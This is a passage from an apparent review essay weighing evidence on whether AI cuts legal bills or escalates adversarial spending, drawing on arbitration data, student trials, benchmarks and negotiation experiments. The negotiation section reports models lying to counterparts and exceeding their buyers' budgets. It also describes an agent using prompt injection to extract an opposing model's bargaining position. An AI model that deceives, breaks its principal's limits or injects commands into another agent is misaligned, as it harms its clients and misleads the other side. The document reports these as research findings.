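For 620 of the wage disputes, Ashenfelter and colleagues also knew what each side had offered. After allowing for the offers and the year, they found that a lawyer raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. Legal fees were about $5,000 for a union and up to $15,000 for an employer, while a permanent 1% pay rise was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer. They therefore estimated that a lawyer was worth hiring for a group of only five to ten employees. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better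 by competing whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither competed. The parties seem to have learned this gradually. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of the disputes in 1978, and by the mid-1990s each side used one about 90% of the time.

Nobody assigned the lawyers at random, so some of the effect may come from lawyers choosing strong cases. In the custody disputes, the fathers who hired lawyers may have been the ones who wanted custody. The Pittsburgh figures also show a weaker trap than the others. Against a defendant without a lawyer, a plaintiff who paid a lawyer a third of the award kept about 55% of the claim, less than the 60% that plaintiffs got on their own. Hiring a lawyer paid off only when the defendant had one too, raising the plaintiff's share from 24% to 43%.

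Lawyers did help employers at first. From 1978 to 1983, employers with lawyers offered raises over half a percentage point higher, which suggests that the lawyers talked them out of unrealistic positions. The effect disappeared in later years. A tool can thus bring benefits early on and later serve mainly to keep up with the opponent.

The wage disputes support the part of the argument about results. They are weaker evidence about bills, because they show what happened when people hired lawyers, whereas AI speeds up lawyers already on the case. Ashenfelter and colleagues did not measure how many hours the lawyers worked or how those hours responded to cost.

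### Lawyers who hold back

Commenting on an early version of the New Jersey study in *Disputing Through Agents*, Gilson and Mnookin (1994) pointed out that a side can hire a lawyer after seeing its opponent hire one, so neither has to go first out of fear. The 2013 version's explanation for why going first still helps is that the proceedings take months and a lawyer who joins early can do more, but its data do not include the dates when the parties hired their lawyers. Whether each side can see what the other is using also matters for AI, because a lawyer's name appears on the first filing, while an opponent's use of AI may never become known.

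Gilson and Mnookin agree that litigation can be a prisoner's dilemma. In their example, two people dispute $100, and each can either disclose all relevant information or hide the unfavourable parts. If both disclose, each gets $50. If both hide, each spends $15 to extract some of the missing information and ends up with $35. If only one hides, that person gets $70 and the other gets $15. Each does better by hiding, whether or not the other hides, so both hide and end up with $35 instead of $50.

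They argue that lawyers can get their clients out of this trap. The clients will probably never meet in court again, but their lawyers might, and a lawyer with a reputation for cooperating can charge more. Each client can start with a cooperative lawyer and switch to a more aggressive one if the opponent does not also choose a cooperative lawyer. Switching is cheap at the start but expensive later, because a new lawyer has to learn the case, and this discourages a client from turning aggressive halfway through. Two cooperative lawyers could use AI to finish sooner and pass the savings on to their clients.

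Cooperation between opposing lawyers can fail if both quietly prolong the case to earn more, or if an important client presses a cooperative lawyer to fight. Gilson and Mnookin saw cooperation among some elite family lawyers in California, while commercial litigators had a reputation for becoming more adversarial. Marcus's *Cooperation and Litigation* (2013) contrasts cooperative German procedure with an American system whose litigators may be less cooperative than ever, though this is his impression from reading, not a measurement. AI may also bring in more self-represented litigants, who have no professional reputation to protect.

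### Discovery after documents went digital

Digitisation is the closest precedent for AI, because it made documents much easier to search. Curl and colleagues argue that litigators responded by raising each other's costs. One side could request far more documents than it needed, and the other could bury the useful documents among thousands of useless ones. Such tactics are older than email. In one case from the paper era, a party printed its documents on dark red, foul-smelling paper. The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute, issued a proclamation calling for cooperation after courts saw more motions, obstruction and unproductive disputes over electronic documents.

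The evidence that total costs stayed high is thin. Curl and colleagues cite an estimate that discovery makes up a third to a half of litigation costs in cases that use it. They also cite a survey in which Fortune 200 companies reported that their average costs in large cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. These figures are self-reported, and they do not separate discovery from other work or show whether the companies faced more or bigger lawsuits. A trade association of civil defence lawyers estimated that parties produce over 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial, but its members' clients often have to produce those pages and would like to produce fewer.

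Curl and colleagues say that the evidence is too limited for firm claims about cause. They mention the legal scholar Alexandra Lahav, who thinks discovery is less of a problem than lawyers claim and wants courts to log discovery requests so that researchers can check. Even good cost data would be hard to interpret, because companies wrote and kept far more once they had email, and two cooperative lawyers would also have had more to read. The history shows that better search does not guarantee lower costs, but not how much of the cost came from opponents trying to hurt each other.

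Discovery also differs from the contest model, in which each side pays only for its own work, because one side's document request creates work the other side must pay for. A request costs little to write and a lot to answer, so the effect of AI depends on which of the two it makes cheaper. If reviewing the bakery's 40,000 emails costs $1 each, a request that took an hour to write imposes a cost of $40,000. If AI reviews them for five cents each, the cost falls to $2,000, and the machine maker would have to request 800,000 emails to impose the original cost, which is more than the bakery has. A large bank might have that many, and Curl and colleagues warn that judges may allow broader requests once each document is cheaper to review, because the rules limit discovery to what is proportional.

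### Longer merger agreements

Merger agreements leave a better record, because public companies have to file many of them with the securities regulator. Coates (2016), in *Why Have M&A Contracts Grown?*, examined 564 agreements to buy public US companies for cash. Their average length grew from 16,994 words in 1994 to 44,730 in 2014, or from 35 single-spaced pages to 88. (Curl and colleagues, who treat the growth as a possible sign of adversarial drafting, date it from 1996 to 2016.)

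Coates, a former merger lawyer, defends much of the added length. He tested whether lawyers were padding contracts to impress clients, and found many clauses on new subjects rather than the same content in more words. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on corporate accounting, for example, buyers began asking target companies to vouch for their disclosure controls. None of the early agreements he sampled had such a clause, but 83% of the late ones did. The share that specified which court would hear disputes rose from 21% to nearly all. The new and newly common clauses he counted made up about a fifth of the words in the late agreements.

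One addition, the top-up option, lets a buyer who already has most of the shares buy enough new ones to complete the merger without a shareholder meeting. Public offers to shareholders that included it took an average of 56 days to complete, compared with 71 days for those without it. Coates notes that this is only a correlation, and he concedes that most of the growth in length is unexplained and that some of it is padding.

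His analysis rules out padding as the whole explanation, but it does not test for an arms race. If a seller's lawyer adds a clause to block a buyer's tactic, and the buyer's lawyer adds an exception to that clause, both additions count as new substance. The top-up option, however, helps both sides close the deal, so neither side's gain cancels the other's. Length alone does not show how many additions were of each kind. It is also a poor measure of the work involved, since a lawyer may copy a long clause from the last deal in seconds.

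Longer contracts might save money by preventing lawsuits. In Thompson's model, AI reduces disputes by making it cheaper to write contracts that cover more of what could go wrong. But it also makes disputes cheaper to fight, which weakens the reason to write a careful contract. If the two effects are about equally large, he expects fewer lawsuits over commercial real estate and big infrastructure projects, where almost any gap in the contract is costly. He expects more lawsuits over mass consumer goods and over accidents, where the parties usually have no contract. These predictions are theoretical, but they show that businesses could save money by having fewer lawsuits even if an opponent absorbed the savings within each one.

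### When one side had no lawyer

So far the argument has mostly concerned disputes in which both sides have lawyers, but in many disputes at least one side does not. According to Curl and colleagues, more than 70% of defendants in debt collection lawsuits lose because they never respond, although many of the claims lack merit and responding is not complicated. These defendants have no legal bill for AI to reduce. If a chatbot helps them file an answer, it may make the contest more even instead of escalating it.

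The older evidence suggests that people without lawyers have a lot to gain from legal help. In Pittsburgh, when the defendant had a lawyer, plaintiffs without one got 24% of their claim, while plaintiffs with one got 65%. Ashenfelter and colleagues also cite a few field studies that offered people lawyers at random and tended to find that it helped, including a 2001 study of tenants. A chatbot that provided even part of this benefit could matter more to people without lawyers than a faster brief does to a large company.

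In the contest model, however, levelling and escalation happen together. Suppose a collector sues over a $4,000 debt, and legal work costs the defendant nine times as much as it costs the collector, who files the same papers thousands of times a year. The defendant wins 10% of the time, and each side spends $360. If AI brings the defendant's cost down to the collector's, the defendant wins half the time and each side spends $1,000. Total spending nearly triples, because a contest costs most when the sides are evenly matched. But the defendant can now expect to keep $1,000 of the $4,000 after costs, instead of $40. Curl and colleagues could be right that legal work would not get cheaper, and the defendant would still be much better off. (Whether that is also fairer depends on who really owes the money, which this model ignores.)

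If AI instead halves both sides' costs, the defendant's work still costs nine times as much and the defendant still wins only 10% of the time. AI therefore evens the odds only if it helps the weaker side more. That is plausible, since debt collectors already have lawyers and templates. But collectors have also been quick to use technology. Curl and colleagues report that debt collection lawsuits grew from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, as technology made it easier to buy old debts and sue over them.

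People without legal training may also struggle to tell a good argument from a bad one. *The New Pro Se* (2026) reports that courts dismissed self-represented plaintiffs' complaints more often when the text showed signs of AI, even though these complaints cited more law. That finding concerns people who chose to sue, so it is weak evidence about defendants who would not have responded without AI.

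Households as a group have not cut their legal spending so far. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) finds that their inflation-adjusted spending in 2025 was 12.1% above its 2010s trend, although more people were representing themselves. Spending was already 8.7% above that trend in 2021, before chatbots were common, so AI cannot explain the whole rise.

### The facts in dispute

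People disagree about whether clients will keep the savings from AI or opponents will absorb them because they disagree about how much extra work helps once both sides have done plenty. If extra work soon stops influencing judges and opponents, bills will fall as AI reduces the cost of doing enough work. If it keeps influencing them, the savings will depend on how much of the freed time lawyers spend on the same case. The number of filings alone can't show this, because a case with twice as many filings at half the cost each costs the same as before.

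For people who had no lawyer, it matters more whether AI cuts their costs by a larger proportion than it cuts their opponents', and whether their filings are good enough to change the result. The effect on total spending depends on how many new disputes people start and how many they settle early or prevent with better contracts. Where the same lawyers face each other repeatedly, much depends on whether each can tell that the other is holding back.

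## Trials of AI on legal drafting, synthesis and analysis

Researchers can test directly whether models are worse at adversarial tasks than at routine ones by giving people realistic legal assignments, randomly choosing who may use AI, and having experts grade the work. Because the groups are chosen randomly, a large enough difference between them can be attributed to the tool rather than to the kind of person who likes using it. The participants in these trials were law students.

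Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, reported the first trial of this kind. In the summer of 2023 they gave sixty students at the University of Minnesota four tasks each, with or without GPT-4, and graded the results blind. GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly, if at all. It helped most with a contract, where grades rose by 0.24 points on a 4.0 scale and the time fell by 32%. Grades rose by 0.17 points for a complaint, which took 24% less time, and by 0.07 points for a section of an employee handbook, which took 21% less. A client memo took 12% less time, but grades fell by 0.07 points.

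### A retrieval tool and a reasoning model

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer kinds of tool in autumn 2024. Vincent AI, from the legal publisher vLex, uses retrieval-augmented generation and supplies ready-made prompts for common legal tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model with no legal database. Each of the 127 participants, all students at the Minnesota and Michigan law schools, completed six assignments like those given to junior associates.

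The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry and colleagues, 2024), sets out the design. Three groups of students rotated through the conditions, so that each student did two assignments without AI, two with Vincent AI and two with o1-preview. Law professors scored each piece of work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. Overall quality was the average of the five scores, and productivity was overall quality divided by the number of minutes the student reported taking.

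That definition matters for adversarial work. Writing a letter that scores 4 in one hour counts as a third more productive than writing one that scores 6 in two. A client may well prefer the quicker letter for a routine matter, but would need the slower one to beat an opponent's letter that scores 5.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives the main results from the first working paper:

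| Measure | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality, in four of the six tasks | up 8% to 15% | up about 10% to 28% |
| Time taken, in five of the six tasks | down 14% to 37% | down 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in all the work | 3 | 11 |

Quality improved mainly on work connected with litigation, and did not improve on the one transactional task, a non-disclosure agreement. Both tools made several assignments clearer, better organised and more professional, and o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis in three of the six. Accuracy improved only with o1-preview and on only one task, in which students analysed a single document, a complaint that the researchers had given them.

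The published version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports statistically significant productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks, with especially strong results for persuasive letters and the analysis of complaints. This range is preferable to the working paper's figures, which were 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview.

Even so, the productivity figures look too large for the changes in quality and time. In the working paper, o1-preview raised quality by at most 28% and cut time by at most 28%. If both had happened on the same task, quality per minute would have risen by 78% rather than the reported 140%. A likely explanation is that the researchers averaged each student's own ratio, so a few very fast students could raise the result. Suppose two students score 5, one in 30 minutes and the other in 120. The average of their ratios is 0.104 points a minute,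 but their average score divided by their average time is 0.067. For a client who pays by the hour, the time saved is a more useful measure.

The hallucination counts are low for both tools. If all 127 students finished everything, each tool contributed to 254 assignments, which works out at about one hallucination in 85 assignments for Vincent AI and one in 23 for o1-preview. Students with Vincent AI produced roughly as many as students with no AI at all. The comparison between the tools is less certain than it looks, because if both were equally prone to hallucinate, chance alone would produce a gap of 3 to 11 or wider about 6% of the time. But the direction makes sense, since only Vincent AI looked its sources up. (Courts have sanctioned lawyers over a handful of invented citations, so even one in 85 is too many to file unchecked.)

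Two law firms, Fredrikson & Byron and Robins Kaplan, helped pay for the study, along with the two law schools. Schwarcz and colleagues disclose that OpenAI and vLex gave the students free access but no money. A more serious weakness is that the researchers registered their plan on 20 December 2024, more than six weeks after the trial ended, so it cannot show which results they were looking for before they saw any.

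### Using AI first and then losing it

The same group next asked whether lawyers who let AI read for them end up understanding less. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning* (April 2026), by Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Daniel Schwarcz, reports a trial with about 100 second- and third-year students at Minnesota. The group ran the trial in the autumn of 2025 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and this time registered its hypothesis beforehand.

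All the work belonged to one project on an unfamiliar topic, servitudes on personal property, which are restrictions that stay attached to an object when it changes hands. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, quotes the instructions and time limits for the four tasks:

| Task | Time limit | Who could use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis: write a memo that combines five sources into one legal rule | 75 minutes | Half of the students |
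| Comprehension: answer six multiple-choice questions with the sources closed | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Application: write a memo applying the rule to a client's facts | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revision: improve the application memo | 20 minutes | Everybody |

In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that students in the AI group uploaded the sources, asked Gemini for a synthesis, checked it against the originals and asked follow-up questions. He compares this to the way associates are supposed to use commercial research tools.

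The students with AI finished the synthesis memo sooner and did far better on it. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports an improvement of 50% to 70%, and Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports nearly 60%. The gain in quality was much larger than in either earlier trial, but the tasks and grading also differed, so the newer model may not account for all of the difference.

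The students who had used AI for the synthesis also wrote better application memos later, when they worked without it. The researchers had expected them to write worse ones because they had not struggled through the sources themselves. The advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of each student's synthesis, which suggests that the better synthesis produced it.

Schwarcz thinks AI helped students understand the law better, and that they retained this understanding. But students could consult their own synthesis memos while writing the application memo, so those who had used AI may simply have had better notes. The closed-book questions are a cleaner test of what students understood. On those, the authors found that early use of AI did not diminish comprehension, which is a weaker claim than saying it improved. The difference may not matter to a firm whose associates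 keep their notes, but it matters a good deal for a lawyer arguing in court, whom Schwarcz also expects to benefit.

Of the tasks in these trials, the application memo came closest to testing expert judgement. Students had to identify the strengths and weaknesses of the client's position, recommend arguments and rebut the other side's. They did this without AI, so the result shows that AI help with reading can improve a person's later judgement. It does not measure how well AI itself would judge.

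The trial lasted about three hours, but the larger worry is long-term. Roberts and Wilkins fear that firms are automating the work that used to turn juniors into experts. Schwarcz told the American Arbitration Association that there is still no data on this, and that he remains cautious about letting first-year students use AI before they have basic skills.

### Stronger writers gained less

In the revision task, all the students had twenty minutes to use Gemini to improve their memos for a client. Most of the weak memos got better, but many of the strong ones got slightly worse. The researchers had expected everyone to improve.

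Schwarcz suspects that tired students working under time pressure deferred too much to the model. It may have made small changes to their wording that blurred the meaning or added repetition, which writers easily miss in their own text because they already know what they meant. The authors advise lawyers not to use AI when they are exhausted or under an artificially tight deadline, though this may be hard to follow the night before a filing is due.

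Part of the decline may be regression to the mean. A memo can score very well partly through luck, such as a generous grader, so the memos with the best first scores tend to score lower on a second grading, regardless of how they are revised. A group that revised without AI would have shown how much of the decline this explains, but every student in the trial used Gemini.

The GPT-4 trial avoided this problem by measuring students' ability by the tasks they had done without AI. It too found that weaker students' grades improved the most on the tasks where the model was useful, while everyone saved about the same amount of time. By contrast, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that Vincent AI mainly increased speed, especially for lower-skilled students, and had more modest effects on quality.

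These results fit Agrawal and colleagues' prediction that gaps between workers narrow early on. In the Dutch acquisitions, the difference in expertise between the two sides' lawyers was what counted. In a dispute, a tool that helps a weak lawyer more than a strong one reduces that difference even when both use it, so a client with an ordinary lawyer gains and a client who paid for an excellent one loses part of the advantage.

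### Persuasive letters that nobody answered

In the 127-student trial, persuasive letters and complaint analysis were among the tasks with the largest productivity gains from AI, while the quality of the non-disclosure agreement did not improve. This is close to the reverse of what would be expected if models were worse at adversarial tasks. In that case, the non-disclosure agreement should have gained most, because such agreements are among the most standardised documents in law, and the persuasive letter least, because it has to persuade someone who may not want to be persuaded.

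One trial with a single transactional task cannot establish that AI is better at litigation than at contracts. In the GPT-4 trial, AI helped more with the contract than with the complaint. A standard agreement may also leave little room for improvement, because students can start from a good form. Analysing a complaint is only partly adversarial, since much of the work is reading one document carefully. Still, the trials do not support the idea that AI stops being helpful when drafting is adversarial.

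These trials provide much less evidence on whether opponents cancel each other's gains, because nobody on the other side replied to the letters. Professors graded each letter against a fixed scale. Three of the five scores were for organisation, clarity and professionalism, the qualities most likely to stop making a difference once every lawyer's letters have them. If AI raised both sides' letters from 4 to 5, a trial would record a 25% improvement for each, but neither client would be closer to winning.

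The time savings have a similar problem. The trials timed assignments with a fixed end, whereas the amount of work in a dispute depends partly on what the opponent does. A student who finishes an assignment early has no reason to continue, but a litigator may spend the time saved on the same case.

Even a trial that measured who won could mislead if it compared lawyers given AI with lawyers who had none. In the contest model, cheaper work improves a side's chances only until the other side's work gets cheaper too. Such a trial would measure the advantage of having AI first, which researchers might report as the benefit of AI. To measure both, they would have to randomise whole disputes, so that neither side had AI in some, one side had it in others, and both had it in the rest. They would then have to record the result, the hours and the bill. None of the trials on written work did this,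 and none measured what happened to a client.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an article by one of the researchers behind the 127-student trial, argues that what matters is whether lawyers using AI outperform comparable lawyers who do not. That is the right comparison for routine work, but in adversarial work it applies only until the other lawyers adopt AI too.

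### Practising lawyers and the cost of checking

Evidence from practising lawyers is scarcer and messier than evidence from the student trials. Early in the spread of generative AI, the law firm Ashurst ran its own five-month experiment and concluded that the technology halved its lawyers' drafting time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers' Drafting Time in Half, UK's Ashurst Says*. That is a larger saving than either tool gave the students, but Ashurst was reporting on itself, and law firms have an interest in impressing clients.

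A public defenders' office in New Jersey tested whether AI could help with everyday work. Experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, in this case a small set of relevant briefs. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports that 66% of the answers had problems, such as a failure to deal with nuances of the legal context. The paper also cites interviews from 2025 in which 85% of public defenders doubted that AI could reliably verify research. The office also worried that case details sent to a commercial model may lose the protection of attorney-client privilege.

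The students were graded on finished work that they had been able to correct, whereas the defenders' figure of 66% refers to the tool's answers before anyone had fixed them. A model that is often wrong can still save time if its mistakes are quick to find.

The time AI saves in drafting depends on how often its drafts are usable. In LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), lawyers needed nearly 13 minutes for a drafting task that AI tools completed in seconds. Suppose a lawyer takes five minutes to check the AI's draft and has to start again whenever it fails. If nine drafts out of ten are usable, the average time falls from 13 minutes to 6.3. If only one in three is usable, it rises to 13.7 minutes, which is slower than working without AI. The 72 lawyers surveyed for the study, all of whom used AI for legal work, seem to recognise the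 importance of checking. Asked what would make them use AI more, 35% put easier checking first, while only 21% chose greater accuracy.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 trial of a tool designed around that problem. The researchers worked with judges and attorneys at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. Defendants there respond in only 6% of debt collection cases. In the rest, the court can grant a default judgment because the defendant never answered. With no opponent to point out flaws in the claim, the court has to find them itself, in about four minutes per case. The researchers audited 188 such judgments and found that the court should have refused 4% outright and reduced the amount in 10%.

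Their assistant checks each case against seven legal requirements and recommends whether to accept it. It first extracts the relevant quotations and tables from the files and confirms that they appear there, then writes its explanation, so the reader can click through to the evidence. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant. The students had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case.

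Students with the assistant judged about 94% of requirements correctly, compared with 88% for those without it, and took about 37 seconds on each instead of 49. They gained most on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact. For example, errors about the balance owed when the original lender wrote off the debt fell by 62%. For requirements where the evidence was easy to find or the reasoning was hard, the time savings were smaller and not statistically significant. Worledge and colleagues suggest looking for tasks where a person can verify an answer faster than they can find one.

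The students caught most but not all of the assistant's mistakes. In a few cases they accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that students without AI had got right. They gained more from following good advice than they lost through these errors. They scored slightly higher than the assistant alone on most requirements, although the difference may be due to chance.

The format of AI assistance seems to matter as much as the model. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Nielsen and others, in which 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting of the original text cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone, which a careful reader has to read in addition to the original, saved no time and improved nothing.

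### How far newer models have moved

Every model in these trials is now out of date. Researchers usually measure progress since then with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks given to each new model. Benchmarks test models working alone, while most of the trials tested people using a model, so a higher score does not necessarily mean more hours saved.

LegalBench, a collection of short legal reasoning tasks, shows steady but modest progress. *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, from the model-testing company Vals AI, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on 1 October 2026, with 88.56%. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in the April 2026 trial, scored 84.32%, so the newer model makes about a quarter fewer mistakes. The best score in early 2023 was roughly 64%, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, so most of the improvement came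 before that trial began. LegalBench is now too easy to distinguish good models, since the top 27 score within four points of each other.

Scores have risen faster on harder benchmarks. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, publishes a benchmark of longer assignments, and a model passes an assignment only if it meets every requirement. The best pass rate rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October, when Vals AI ran the test. On a legal research benchmark scored the same way, the best pass rate rose from 48% in July to 55% in October.

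A model with a 25% pass rate may still meet most of the requirements, because it passes a task only by meeting all of them. A model that meets each of 20 independent requirements 93% of the time will meet all 20 only 23% of the time. In an independent run of Harvey's benchmark, covering 1,251 matters in 24 areas of law, the best plain model met about 83% of the individual criteria. That is a good start for a lawyer who reviews the draft and fixes the rest, but a client without a lawyer may not be able to tell which 17% the model missed.

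Scores also fall when questions call for practical knowledge of one field. Vals AI's *Immigration Bench Leaderboard and Methodology* covers 262 questions about US immigration law, which experts wrote to resemble those of seven kinds of user. The best model on 28 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 75.44%. But in a Stanford study that Toohey (2026) describes in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*, sixteen law professors answered 40 questions about contract law and then compared answers blind. They preferred the AI's answer to a professor's in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons.

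The nearest evidence on how much faster the students would be with today's models comes from outside law. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers complete professional tasks with one of 13 models, and found that each year of model progress cut the time by 8%. At that rate, an assignment that took 75 minutes with o1-preview in the autumn of 2024 would take about 63 minutes two years later. The gains were larger for analysis than for work in which the model had to use other software, so legal research could improve more slowly than memo-writing.

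The published benchmarks do not settle whether models are still weaker at adversarial work. The data company micro1, whose employees wrote *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, publishes two that come close to the question. The best model scored 58% on ContractBench, which covers contract review, and the best score was 50% on RedlineBench, which covers multi-turn negotiations over software contracts. The eight-point gap does not show that models do worse when there is someone to bargain with, because the two tests use different tasks and scoring rules. The lawyers' rubrics also measure the quality of the drafting, not the deal a client would have ended up with.

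## What is known about AI in negotiation and advocacy

In the student trials, AI helped a good deal with persuasive letters, but no opponent replied to them. Bargaining is the easiest setting for studying whether models do worse when an opponent responds, because the result is a sum of money. Most of the experiments so far involve negotiating over chairs, cars and job offers, and very few involve lawyers.

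### Models that bargain with each other

The largest experiment was a competition at MIT. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, asked 253 people to write instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other about 120,000 times over a chair, a lease and a job. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in the results came from the instructions. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals but gained less from each one, while dominant agents gained more from the deals they closed. The most successful agent overall prepared at length before making an offer, working out its priorities, its walk-away price and the other side's likely aims. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the competition.

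The agent that took the most for itself used a trick called prompt injection. Its messages contained commands that made the opposing model reveal its bargaining position. In routine work there is no opponent to attack the tool in this way. But in settlement talks, a model that knows the bakery would accept $280,000 might disclose this to the machine maker's model, and the bakery might never find out. (GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so the result does not show how often the trick would work today.)

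Other researchers have varied the models instead of the instructions. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over the prices of real products, including cars and houses. They compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals between DeepSeek-R1 and three weaker models. The weaker models got about 9.5% less for the same goods when selling and paid about 2% more when buying.

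Some models also broke their instructions by agreeing to pay more than their buyer's budget. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the three weaker models, did this in about 12% of cases, compared with 1.7% for DeepSeek-R1. Models with generous budgets tended to accept any price within the budget instead of pressing for a better one. Their discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller than those of models with tight budgets, though part of the gap arises because a buyer with little money can only close at a low price. If settlement talks work the same way, a client whose lawyer tells a model that the client would pay up to $400,000 may end up paying close to that.

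In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents trade real belongings for them in December 2025. In two parallel markets, each person had an even chance of getting a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of the stronger Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in trades with a median price of only $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference, although a small effect could easily go undetected in a market of this size.

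The people with the weaker model didn't notice that they were worse off. Participants rated the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 participants who had each model once, 17 preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that chance could easily produce. These participants could compare two results, which a client with only one settlement can't do. Clients may therefore be slow to notice that the other side's lawyer has a better tool.

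*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that flagship models closed every deal in simulated supply-chain bargaining and lost about 1% of the gains the two sides could have made together. The weakest group of models lost 9%, about half of it through failed or irrational deals. Flagship models were also better at taking advantage of a seller who was in a hurry, much as a litigator might press an opponent who is short of cash.

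Bargaining over many terms may be harder. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had models negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms, such as price, delivery and warranty. In some runs, one side received a ranked list of what the other side wanted. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood the list, but having it didn't reliably help them. When only the seller had the list, the seller did worse than with no list, and the buyer did better. Sellers conceded what buyers wanted without getting enough in return.

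The same behaviour would be expensive for the bakery. If its lawyer learned that the machine maker badly wanted to keep the dispute out of the press, a good negotiator would trade a confidentiality clause for more money, while a model that behaved like these sellers might offer the clause for free. Cosentino and colleagues had the models name a concession and a demand before each offer, but the final agreements were no more efficient. They used two models from 2025, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, so newer ones may do better.

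### Models against trained negotiators

The best comparison with people comes from *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), in which students at the end of an MBA negotiation course bargained with GPT-5. In a property sale where only the price was open, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the available gains on average and the students took 39.7%. But every student played the seller, so the role may explain part of the difference.

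The second exercise was a job offer negotiation with seven issues. The students played both roles and had just been coached in this type of negotiation. They took 53.8% of the gains, more than GPT-5, but the difference could be due to chance. About 92% of the negotiations in each exercise ended in a deal. These results count against the claim that models are generally worse when an opponent can respond. But the participants were business students rather than experienced litigators, and a course assignment has lower stakes than a lawsuit.

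The models in the study also lied, mostly about things the other side couldn't check. By the researchers' measure, when models bargained with each other, GPT-5.2 lied in about 34% of negotiations and Grok-4 in about 11%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in 23% of negotiations over several issues and 50% of those over price alone. American lawyers may not lie to an opponent about material facts, so a lawyer who let such a model negotiate would have to read its messages before they went out, which would use up some of the time saved.

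### When both sides have the tool

In a negotiation over price alone, an extra dollar for one side is a dollar less for the other. Better tools can help both sides only by saving time or rescuing deals that would otherwise fail. When there are several issues, both sides can also gain from the terms of the deal. Suppose a bakery would settle a claim against a machine maker for $300,000 in cash. The machine maker could instead offer $270,000 plus spare parts that cost it $20,000 but are worth $60,000 to the bakery. The bakery would be $30,000 better off, and the machine maker would save $10,000.

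Some models are good at finding such trades. In another job negotiation in *PieArena*, two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96% of the possible joint gains, compared with 87% for 23 pairs of students. But two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 achieved only 80%, or 90% when the researchers added software that helped the model track both sides' interests and plan ahead. This part of the benefit remains when both sides have AI, because these trades don't make one side better off at the other's expense.

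People who use AI as an adviser may lose much of its benefit. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, where everyone in a group had the same kind of AI help. In one version the AI was an adviser that recommended offers, in another it commented on the player's own offers, and in a third it could act for the player. Only the third version significantly raised a group's total gains. The AI's offers were better than people's own in every version, but players with an adviser often changed or ignored them. The adviser was still the most popular version, preferred by 44% of players, compared with 19% for the version that acted for them.

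In a chip game, players who overrode their AI adviser usually made their offers worse, because each chip had a fixed value and the AI had been given that value. Lawyers who review every AI offer before it goes out can also override the AI, but in a lawsuit they may have good reasons based on information it doesn't have.

There is much less evidence from disputes. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) used 330 real civil disputes to simulate mediation, with language models playing the participants. Such a simulation can show how models respond to each other, but *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports that existing studies disagree on how closely bargaining between models resembles bargaining between people. No good study compares what happens when practising lawyers negotiate settlements and neither side, one side or both sides use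 AI. Such a study would cost less than an experiment covering whole lawsuits, since two lawyers can negotiate a mock settlement in an afternoon.

### Briefs and the judges who read them

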